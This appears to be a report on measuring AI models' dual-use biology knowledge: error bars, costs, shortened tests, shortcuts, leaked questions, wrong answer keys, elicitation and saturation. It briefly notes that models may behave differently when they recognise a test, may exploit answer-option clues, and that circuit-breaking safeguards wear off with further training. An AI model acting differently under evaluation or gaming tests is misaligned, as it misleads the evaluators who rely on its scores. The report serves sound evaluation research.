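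Some developers therefore give testers special versions of a model. They may turn off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block hazardous requests, but the model itself can still refuse. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a "railfree" or "helpful-only" version has neither these outside guardrails nor the learned habit of refusing. Testing such a version is the best way to find out what a model knows, and the results are relevant to anyone worried about stolen models or broken safeguards, but they do not show how much help an ordinary user would get.

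SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) uses several of these versions. With the classifiers off, OpenAI's model scored about 61% on both VCT and VCT-v2, an update that makes the answers harder to find through shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored roughly three points lower on each. GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on HPCT, but it did worse on World Class Biology and on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers standard laboratory methods. SecureBio concludes that the model did not improve consistently across domains.

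All of these scores are refusal-corrected. On VCT, four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards scored between about 59% and 62%, far above the 21.6% that SecureBio now gives as the expert baseline. The safeguards made little difference to accuracy on the questions the model answered, but this is weak evidence about the more dangerous questions that VCT omits.

### How precise a score is

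Is a three-point improvement on VCT real? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a single run with right-or-wrong marking, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

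With *p* = 0.61 and VCT's 322 questions, this is √(0.61 × 0.39 / 322) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is 61% ± 5.3 points. A difference between two scores is less certain still, because both contain chance variation:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

For scores of 61% and 58%, the interval is about ±7.6 points, so by this calculation the three-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT in April 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June. Each step from one model to the next is smaller than 7.6 points, but the total rise since April is nine points, so the longer trend is clearer.

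SecureBio gives a much smaller margin for GPT-5.5, ±0.3 points. This can hardly include the variation that comes from which questions happen to be on the test, and probably reflects only the variation between repeated runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first kind of variation data noise and the second prediction noise. A margin that covers only prediction noise is enough for a claim about performance on these 322 questions, but a claim about virology troubleshooting in general needs one that covers both.

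Repeated runs reduce only the prediction noise. If *K* is the number of runs,

SE² = (question variance + answer variance / K) / n.

With one run, the two variances add up to p(1 − p), which gives the formula above. More runs shrink the answer variance, so the standard error of a score averaged over several runs is at most 2.7 points. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The answer variance is then twice the question variance, and ten runs cut the standard error by 37%. If the same were true of VCT, ten runs would cut its standard error from 2.7 to about 1.7 points.

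Setting the temperature to 0 would also make the runs agree, but Miller advises against it because it can change the score. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to certainty across a set of true-or-false questions, it averages 67% at the normal temperature. At 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, and its average rises to 75%.

The upper bound holds only if the questions are independent. When several questions are about the same passage of text, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. The formula also leaves out variation from the choice of prompt, grader and temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that this variation does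 not shrink as the test gets longer. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Testers can detect smaller differences by comparing two models question by question. Most questions that are easy for one model are easy for the other. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose that in single runs of VCT the newer model gets ten more questions right than the older model, a lead of 3.1 percentage points. If it correctly answers 15 questions that the older model misses, and misses 5 that the older model gets right, the 95% interval for the lead is ±2.7 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. If those numbers are 30 and 20, the lead is the same but the interval grows to ±4.3 points, and the lead could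 reasonably be due to chance.

Pairing can detect smaller differences when each model takes the test many times. Wang calculates the smallest significant difference between two typical models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. It is 11 points when comparing two single-run averages, 8 with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many runs. A three-point gain on VCT may therefore be detectable, since SecureBio runs the test at least ten times per model, but the two averages are not enough to establish it. Wang recommends that testers publish results for each question, ideally from several runs, so that others can make the paired comparison.

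## Why static tests are cheap and repeatable, and how they are shortened

SecureBio can run VCT ten or more times on each new model because a static benchmark costs little to use. Most of the money goes into writing and checking the questions. According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study with enough participants costs millions. Testing another model with the finished benchmark costs a fraction of the development price. SecureBio builds benchmarks itself and gives only round figures, but the differences are large enough that the comparison would hold even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

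If a benchmark costs $200,000 to develop and $1,000 to run on each model, testing 40 models costs $240,000, or $6,000 per model. Running a $2 million uplift study on each of the 40 would cost $80 million. SecureBio expects that researchers might repeat such studies once a year, but not for every new model.

### What a run costs

The price of a run depends mainly on how much text the model reads and writes, since hosting companies charge by the token. Stanford's HELM project, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), tested 30 models under the same conditions on 42 sets of questions and other short tasks, using 17.4 million queries and 12.2 billion tokens. The commercial models cost $38,001 in fees, and the open ones required about 19,500 hours of computing on graphics processors. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*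 (2026) puts the total cost at roughly $100,000. Fees for a single commercial model ranged from $85 to $10,926.

Reasoning models cost more to test because the tester also pays for the reasoning they write before each answer. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models, or $430 each, and about $2,400 testing more than 80 other models, or less than $30 each. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis put the cost of running Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5 at about $2,200, or roughly a dollar per question, its highest for any model so far.

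The effort setting can change the cost of a test run as much as the choice of model. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its whole suite, which includes agentic tests, at five effort settings of Claude Fable 5.1. The lowest setting produced 13.1 million output tokens and a score of 58, and the highest produced 143.7 million and a score of 66. At $50 per million, the output tokens alone would cost about $655 at the lowest setting and $7,185 at the highest.

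*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. This does little to reduce testers' costs, because the models that most need testing are the newest and most expensive. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) points out that thorough testing costs millions of dollars a year, while the abilities it measures soon become cheap enough for many people to use. In a sensitive domain, a tester who saves money by running a model at a low effort setting may therefore miss abilities that ordinary users will be able to afford a year later.

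A static test of an expensive reasoning model can now cost as much as an agentic test of a cheaper model. The cost of agentic tests varies widely. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at agentic tasks, or less than $2 per attempt, and Hugging Face lists a single run of one agentic benchmark, GAIA, at $2,829. Static tests have a clearer advantage in that testers can shorten them more.

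### What makes a run repeatable

To check a score, a second tester needs the same questions, the exact prompts, the software that ran and marked them, and a model that has not changed. Liang and colleagues published all of HELM's prompts, model replies and software. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks, often under different conditions. Liang and colleagues also found that details of the prompt could move one model's accuracy on one task from 30% to 80%, a far wider range than Epoch AI saw on GPQA Diamond.

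Outsiders can rerun HELM's leaderboards. For each version, Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* gives the settings, such as a limit of 1,000 questions per test, and names a file that lists the tests. The version matters because one of the older leaderboards went from three trials per test to one. The example command specifies a dated release of GPT-3.5, so that the tester does not get whichever release OpenAI currently serves.

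Publishing a model's reply to every test item also saves money, because others can count refusals differently or check the grading without running the model again. Hugging Face points out that companies, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for overlapping runs because earlier testers published only a final percentage.

The model is often the hardest part of a test to hold constant. Anyone can keep a copy of an open model, but a commercial model usually runs only on servers that its developer or a hosting company controls. Claude Fable 5 is an extreme case because its filters refused some questions and diverted others to Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding program, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the switch appeared only in a separate log. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI recorded 93.18% when Opus 4.8 could answer in its place and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong,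 which moved Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th. Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time, so the same test could produce a different score even if the underlying model stayed the same. Anthropic also withdrew Fable 5 after its launch, and outside testers could not repeat their runs while it was unavailable.

Other changes are harder to notice. A hosting company may round a model's internal numbers to save memory, or switch software, without changing the model's name. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried to detect such changes from a model's answers. They asked each of 16 hosted models 500 questions a second time and looked for the closest match among the answers they had collected earlier. This correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The match is never perfect, because a hosted model does not exactly reproduce its own answers,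 and the method might fail against a model trained to evade it.

### Secret questions

Outsiders cannot rerun a test if they cannot see the questions. SecureBio considers this a trade-off for hazardous subjects. A test provides better evidence when its questions closely match a specific threat, but such questions may be too dangerous to publish. Secrecy also helps keep the questions out of training data. However, readers then have to trust that the questions are relevant and the answer key is correct.

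FutureHouse could find the likely errors in Humanity's Last Exam because the exam's questions were public. A private virology test with as many errors might go uncorrected for years, because its readers would see only a percentage score.

Test developers have options between full publication and full secrecy. HELM's medical leaderboard includes public tests, gated tests that require approval or credentials, and private tests that only specific organisations can use. SecureBio suggests sharing hazardous questions privately with outside auditors, who can repeat the run, and publishing a detailed account of the method. WMDP's public proxy questions allow much wider scrutiny, but their value depends on how well they stand in for the sensitive ones.

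The questions may also have to stay secret from the company whose model is being tested. Fable 5 users had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the replies for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its private questions on those terms. The owner of a secret biology test faces the same choice between exposing the questions and having no score for an important model.

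### How much one item contributes

Costs and secrecy would both be easier to manage if testers could ask fewer questions. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from human testing, helps them decide which questions to keep. A common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that probability rises around that point. A computer estimates all three from the grid of right and wrong answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar formula for whole benchmarks instead of single items.

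The table shows how likely a weaker model (ability 0) and a stronger model (ability 1) are to answer each of three invented items correctly.

| Item | Difficulty *b* | Discrimination *a* | Weaker model | Stronger model | Information at θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty, sharp | 0.5 | 2 | 27% | 73% | 1.00 |
| Medium difficulty, blunt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% | 0.06 |
| Very easy | −3 | 2 | 99.75% | 99.97% | 0.004 |

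Suppose a tester does not know which of the two models is answering. A correct answer to the sharp item is 2.7 times as likely to come from the stronger model as from the weaker one. For the very easy item the ratio is only 1.002, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of which model gave it. A wrong answer would be much stronger evidence, but even the weaker model gives one less than three times in a thousand. An item that every model passes adds one point to every score, so it does not help separate the models, and neither does an item that every model fails.

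The last column measures this more generally. An item's information is

information = a² × P × (1 − P),

which is largest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five items like the sharp one give a standard error of 0.2. Getting the same precision would take 400 blunt items or nearly 7,000 very easy ones.

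The formula lets a very weak model's chance of success fall to zero, which is too low for multiple-choice tests, where a model can score by guessing. A longer version adds a term for guessing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that this term improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks, but they were scoring written replies, so the result is weak evidence about four-option tests such as WMDP.

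### Two ways to shorten a test

A fixed short test gives every model the same items, chosen as the most informative, while an adaptive test chooses items for each model. It typically starts by assuming that the model has average ability, poses the most informative item for that level, revises the estimate after the answer, and repeats. Stronger models therefore soon get harder questions.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried both methods on eight benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items, using answers from up to 192 models. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth, so they do not measure hazardous knowledge. The team built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each of three broad traits in the data, and tried them on models whose answers had not been used to choose the items. The results were similar to those of the full benchmarks, with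 rank correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89 (1 means the models are ranked in the same order).

However, random sets of 25 items reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87. Careful selection reduced the error in the estimates by 24% for one trait and 15% for another, but by only 3% for the third. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Much of the saving therefore comes from the original tests having far more questions than a rough ranking needs.

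*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of hazardous knowledge, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. An adaptive test needed 78 of them to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full test, while 78 random questions reached 0.86. The team calculated these figures on ten models at a time, so a correlation of 0.90 leaves room for many small ranking errors. If every model swaps places with a neighbour, the correlation is still 0.94. Seventy-eight questions are enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to decide which of two similar models knows more biology.

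A more ambitious aim is to predict scores on tests the model has not taken. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. They used a version of IRT that allows for several abilities to estimate the items' properties from 55 models. They then gave the other ten models a small set of items from some tasks and predicted their scores on different tasks. After 16 adaptively chosen items, the predictions for 112 such tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. After 128 items, the average error was still between 5 and 6 points.

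Krumdick and colleagues also considered each item's price. With GPT-4o, an average question from a task about faulty tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. They divided each item's expected information by its expected number of tokens and chose the items with the highest ratio. This cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Picking the cheapest items worked much worse because many were uninformative.

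These predictions work because models that do well on one task tend to do well on others. In sensitive domains, the model of most concern may be an exception, such as one with extra training in biology, and a forecast from 16 general questions could easily miss it. The predictions' average error of almost 7 points is also more than twice the three-point gain on VCT between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A short general test therefore cannot replace a virology test, although it could help a tester decide which models to examine first.

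Agentic tests are much harder to shorten than static ones. According to Hugging Face, researchers have cut the computing needed for static benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while largely preserving the ranking of models. For agentic benchmarks, the largest reduction is by a factor of 2 to 3.5, because each task is long and its outcome varies from one attempt to the next.

Shortening a static test is not always worthwhile, because estimating the items' difficulty and discrimination first requires collecting answers from many models. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend running the whole benchmark if it is small or will be used only once. VCT has only 322 questions, so its owners have little reason to shorten it.

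### Why the chosen items may fail on new models

An item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models that supplied the answers. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as permanent properties of the question. When more capable models arrive, they may all pass an item that used to separate the best models from the rest. The sharp item in the table has an information value of 1.00 for a model with an ability of 0.5, but only about 0.01 for one with an ability of 3.5. Twenty-five such items would then give a standard error of 2.0 instead of 0.2, which is too large to estimate the new model's ability with any confidence.

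The full benchmark might still contain questions hard enough for that model, but the shortened version may have lost them. Before fitting the formula, Krumdick and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both removed items on which all the models gave the same result. This makes sense statistically, because if every model fails an item, the data cannot show whether it is slightly too hard, far too hard or has a wrong answer key. But the items that no current model can answer may be the most useful for testing the next generation.

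If a developer trains a new model heavily on one subject, or some of the questions have leaked into its training data, items that were hard for earlier models may also become easy while others stay hard. The old difficulty values would then be in the wrong order, and an adaptive test would choose the wrong questions.

When few models are tested, an item can look extremely discriminating just because it happens to split the group perfectly. Human exams often have thousands of test-takers, while these studies have at most a couple of hundred models. To measure the problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models in half and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items from AdvBench, a test of refusals. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme values towards ordinary ones raised this to 68%.

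There is little evidence on how well short tests work on later models. All three teams chose the models for their main checks at random, so closely related models could be used both to build a short test and to check it. The largest study includes 36 models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Krumdick and colleagues also left reasoning models out of their main analysis. They did try one that was not in their data, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks and found no significant loss of accuracy, but one model is not enough to settle the question. Until someone tests the method on several generations of models, it is safer to run the full benchmark on each new leading model and use the short version for frequent checks in between, such as comparing successive versions during training.

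## How scores mislead: shortcuts, leaks, weak prompting and saturation

Running the full benchmark on each new model avoids the errors of a shortened test, but it does not correct for faulty questions or poor prompting. A score with a small standard error can still be wrong for these reasons, because the standard error measures only chance variation.

| Fault | What happens | Usual effect on the score | Main remedies |
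|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | The options give the answer away | Too high | Removing guessable questions; free-text answers |
| Contamination | The model met the question in training | Too high | Hidden questions |
| Wrong answer key | The key contradicts the correct answer | Too low | Expert audits |
| Weak elicitation | The setup does not bring out the model's full ability | Too low | Better prompts, tools, further training |
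| Saturation | The best models score almost the same | Differences disappear | Harder questions, with separate scores |

### Clues in the answer options

Suppose a question asks why bakers leave dough to rest, and the options are "to cool it", "to dry it", "to save flour" and "to let the yeast produce gas, which makes the loaf lighter". Someone who saw only the options might still pick the last one. Question writers often add detail to the correct answer to make it defensible and put less work into the wrong ones.

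*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, or 28% after the standard correction for guessing. This rule requires no knowledge of biology. The team then gave three language models only the answer options and removed the 405 of 1,273 questions (31.8%) that all three answered correctly. Three models guessing blindly and independently would all have been right on only about 20 questions. The remaining 868 questions make up WMDP-Bio Robust. The filter is imperfect because a question stays in the test if even one of the three models missed the clue.

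O'Brien and colleagues also built a version that never presents the answer options together. For each of 1,076 questions, a program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, adjusts for length and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. The team ran both versions on models it had trained from scratch without texts on hazardous biology. Tampering with these models' internal activity raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores on the second version, so it may have improved their test-taking rather than their knowledge of biology. In another experiment, training on deliberately false texts about biological threats often raised scores, although false texts should not teach correct facts. The team suspects that the texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to use clues in the tests.

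However, a model that answers without seeing the question may be reasoning about the options rather than using a superficial shortcut. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) showed 12 models only the answer options from three general tests. All 12 beat random guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. The team read samples of the models' written reasoning and found that some models picked the odd one out, while others ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When models guessed the question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU if their answer was correct, but only 9% and 13% of the time if it was wrong.

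Some of the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed may have been sound, because working out a missing question takes knowledge of the subject. The evidence for this is indirect. Balepur and colleagues did not test WMDP, could not rule out leaked questions, and relied on written reasoning that may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Inferring a question from its answer options is of little use outside an exam, because someone with a failed experiment has no list of four explanations to work back from.

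Taking the options away shows how much they help. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of this drop is simply the loss of lucky guesses, which a measure from Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, takes into account. If a model answers a share *F* of the questions correctly without options and guesses blindly among *k* options on the rest, it should score *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*. Exploitation is the amount by which its multiple-choice score *M* exceeds this:

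exploitation = M − [F + (1 − F) / k].

For the medical exams, the expected score is 50.9% + 49.1%/4 ≈ 63.2%, so exploitation is about 19 points. Blind guessing would account for the other 12 points of the drop. Even the 19 points may overstate the models' use of clues, because some exam questions ask for the best of the listed options and make little sense without the list. Raman and colleagues removed such questions before comparing formats, but Nananukul and Kejriwal used the full set.

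The answer options do not help all models equally. The two models with special medical training dropped the most when the options were removed, by 40.0 and 37.6 points. The average lead of a developer's larger model over its smaller one also grew, from 10.1 to 13.4 points, so multiple-choice scores understate the gap between small and large models.

Raman and colleagues found that tougher wrong options did not reliably reduce the exploitation of shortcuts and sometimes made it worse. Replacing one option with a statement that no other option is correct worked better, because the other options may then all be wrong. Free-text questions remove the options, but they need a reliable grader. SecureBio took another approach with VCT-v2, its shortcut-resistant update of the virology test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored nearly the same on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts had not added much to its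 score on the original.

### Leaked questions

Language models are trained on web pages, papers and code, and public benchmarks appear in all three. A model trained on a question often enough may repeat the answer without being able to solve a similar problem. This usually inflates the score, and the effect is hard for outsiders to measure because most developers do not publish their training data.

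One precaution is a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that test writers put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on one of the files. The method fails if developers don't search for the string, or if someone copies a question into a forum post without it.

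A hidden set of questions is harder to get around. Developers publish some questions, keep the rest private and compare a model's results on the two sets. LAB-Bench has a hidden set. *GIM* (2026), a general test whose tasks each combine several mental abilities, has 615 public and 205 private questions. Its developers estimate a model's ability separately from each set, using item response theory to allow for differences in difficulty, and review any model whose two estimates differ by more than two standard errors.

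This check detects only large leaks. With sets of these sizes and scores around 50%, two standard errors come to about eight percentage points. If a model had memorised a tenth of the public questions, its public score would rise by only five points, because it would have answered half of those questions correctly anyway. The check would usually miss a leak of that size.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for memorisation by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the original question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, did this for 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest for 9.3%. Models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, by an average of 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them. These results are consistent with memorisation but don't prove it, because a model can also infer a question from its options, as Balepur and colleagues showed,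 and a better model should be better at this.

If a model can reconstruct a quarter of the questions, and memorisation explains its whole 7.4-point advantage on them, memorisation adds about two points to its overall score. The true effect could be larger, since a model may have memorised an answer without being able to reproduce the question. For every model, though, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

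### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key usually lowers the scores of good models, because it marks their correct answers as wrong. Humanity's Last Exam was especially vulnerable to wrong keys because its organisers kept only questions that leading models failed. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. The filter leaves 190 sound questions. Most of the 50 faulty ones also survive, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys therefore rises from 5% to about 21%.

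FutureHouse's 2025 audit of Humanity's Last Exam found an error rate of 29% (±3.7 points) among chemistry and biology answers, counting an answer as wrong if published research contradicted it. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. The organisers then reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset themselves and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The gap between the two audits therefore comes partly from how each decided that an answer was wrong, but even 18% is large for a test that developers use to compare models a few points apart.

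*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam, approving 668 of the 2,500 questions as released, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only an answer's explanation, which does not count towards the score, so the 73% of questions not approved as released did not all have wrong answers.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam |
|---|---|---|
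| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |

All the models' scores rose, mostly by 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text questions whose wording or answer had changed. The ranking of the models barely changed, so the errors had mainly made them all look weaker than they were.

These corrections call for some caution. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, and they used several AI models to check answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but the process could still bias the answer key towards answers that models tend to give. A review by independent specialists working without AI would be a useful check.

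Full audits are expensive, so it helps to know where to look first. Nananukul and Kejriwal picked out questions on which all 12 of their models were marked wrong and at least eight chose the same answer. Such agreement can point to a bad key or to a mistake that the models share. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-examine apparent failures and sort them into model errors, benchmark errors and grader errors, in which the grading program rejects a correct answer. Checking only the failures can never find wrong answers that the key lists as correct, so an auditor should also check a sample of the answers that earned credit.

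Errors in a test's answer key can also expose a leak. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly should score about 90%. A score of 98% would suggest that the model had learned the key itself.

### Weak elicitation

A test score measures how well a model did under one setup. A determined user can try other prompts, allow more time, add a search engine or, with an open model, train it further. The score is therefore a lower bound on what such a user could get from the model on the same questions, unless shortcuts or leaks have inflated it.

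Simple changes to how a model is tested can make a large difference to its score. Balepur and colleagues ran 12 models on the three general tests with and without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and test. Tools can also raise scores. GPT-5.5 gained 10.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam when it used them.

Repeated attempts help too. If a model has an independent 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The user still has to recognise the right answer. This is easy when the answer is a computer program that either runs or crashes, but much harder when checking each suggestion takes a week in the laboratory.

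Two models can have similarly low scores on a test of hazardous knowledge even though one still has that knowledge, and further training can reveal it when ordinary prompts do not. O'Brien and colleagues compared two ways of keeping hazardous biology out of an open model: circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous material, and removing texts on the subject before training begins. Both lowered WMDP scores, but the effect of circuit breaking quickly wore off with further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. The models trained without the hazardous texts did not recover the knowledge this way, and they largely resisted learning it even over 10,000 steps of training on relevant biology papers.

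Even a model that does lack hazardous knowledge may do well if it can look things up. The same team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained without the hazardous texts still did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A test without search therefore understates what a model can do with search. O'Brien and colleagues add that a user with the same search tool could find and read the paper, so the model's contribution may be small.

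The remedy is to test the model with the tools, reasoning time and further training that the relevant user could plausibly have. A hospital choosing a model for its staff can reasonably test it on normal settings. A government institute that wants to know what a skilled attacker could do with an open model should try much harder to get the best performance from it. Neither can show that it has found the best setup, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

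Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues look for signs of this in unexpected patterns of answers.

### When the best models all score the same

To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, analysed 60 text benchmarks. For each one they took the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, and compared the gap with its standard error:

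saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²).

The index is 1 when the two scores are identical and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation. Of those 29, 14 scored at least 0.9.

The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. It uses the square root of the number of questions, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, so GPQA Diamond's 198 questions count as about 14. In Vals AI's September ranking, the tenth model was 2.27 points behind the first. Using the tenth model in place of the fifth gives an index of 0.93, or very high saturation. With all 198 questions, the index would be 0.39, which is moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed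 little, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. "Nearly half" is therefore a rough estimate, while the comparison of one benchmark with another is more reliable.

A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this difference could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index depends on the number of questions. Free-text tests were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

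Hiding the test data did not prevent saturation either, although this is weak evidence because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The result is plausible, since secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers but the model can still become good enough to work them out. A private virology test can therefore saturate without any leaks.

In dual-use biology, saturation affects some questions more than others. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), used item response theory to examine what newer models can do that older ones could not. Many tasks no longer provided useful information, but some hard ones still separated the models. Recent gains came mostly on difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

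An overall percentage can hide large gains on a test's hardest questions. Suppose all leading models answer the same 160 of a test's 200 questions correctly. An older model also solves 10 of the 40 hard questions that remain, and a newer model solves 20. The overall score rises only from 85% to 90%, but the newer model has doubled its score on the questions that matter most. Testers can show this gain by reporting results on the hard questions separately. They should use earlier models to identify those questions, because picking the ones on which the new model improved would exaggerate its gain.

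### What a saturated test still shows

If a test is valid, saturation near the top of the scale can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues note that it may mean models have mastered the task. They distinguish this from stagnation, in which the best models score alike but well below the maximum, perhaps because the questions are flawed or all current models share a weakness. In a sensitive domain, near-perfect scores on a valid test are evidence that the models have the knowledge it tests, even though the scores no longer show which model knows more.

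A test that no longer separates the leading models can still separate weaker ones. On the medical licensing questions in MedQA, the six larger models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored within 5.9 points of each other, while the six smaller ones ranged from 67.5% to 94.0%. Differences among weaker models matter to a hospital that must keep patient data on its own computers and can only run a small model, and to anyone tracking how quickly hazardous knowledge reaches models that people can run without a company's safeguards.

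Models' written work contains information about their ability beyond their scores. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether correct answers to easy questions can predict performance on hard ones. The researchers took questions in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. A judge model compared how different models solved them, including their reasoning and tool use, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict each newer model's ability on harder questions. The average squared error of these predictions was 5.3 times smaller than with scores alone.

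This result is promising, but the method was compared with a weak baseline. All the judged answers were correct, so the scores could not distinguish between the models. The score-only prediction gave each new model the average ability of the earlier ones, which assumes no progress. Extending the recent trend would have been a more demanding baseline.

The method also needs access to the models' reasoning, which many commercial developers do not release in full. Hiding the reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in science, coding and cybersecurity. In mathematics and science, the judge was no more accurate than the simple average in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, so a tester who relied on this method could miss a sudden jump in ability.

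## How HELM and other averages weight many benchmarks

A fault in one benchmark matters less when a tester averages many, as long as the benchmarks have different faults. Most public rankings of models therefore combine several benchmarks into an index. Every such index weights its benchmarks, even if its makers never chose the weights. Stanford's HELM developers have combined scores in two ways and explained why they switched.

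### The grid of 2022

The first version of HELM presented its results as a grid of scenarios and metrics. Liang and colleagues defined a scenario as a combination of task, subject area and language, such as answering questions about English news articles. They chose 16 core scenarios and tried to apply seven kinds of metric to each.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often, or how nearly, the model gives the right answer |
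| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
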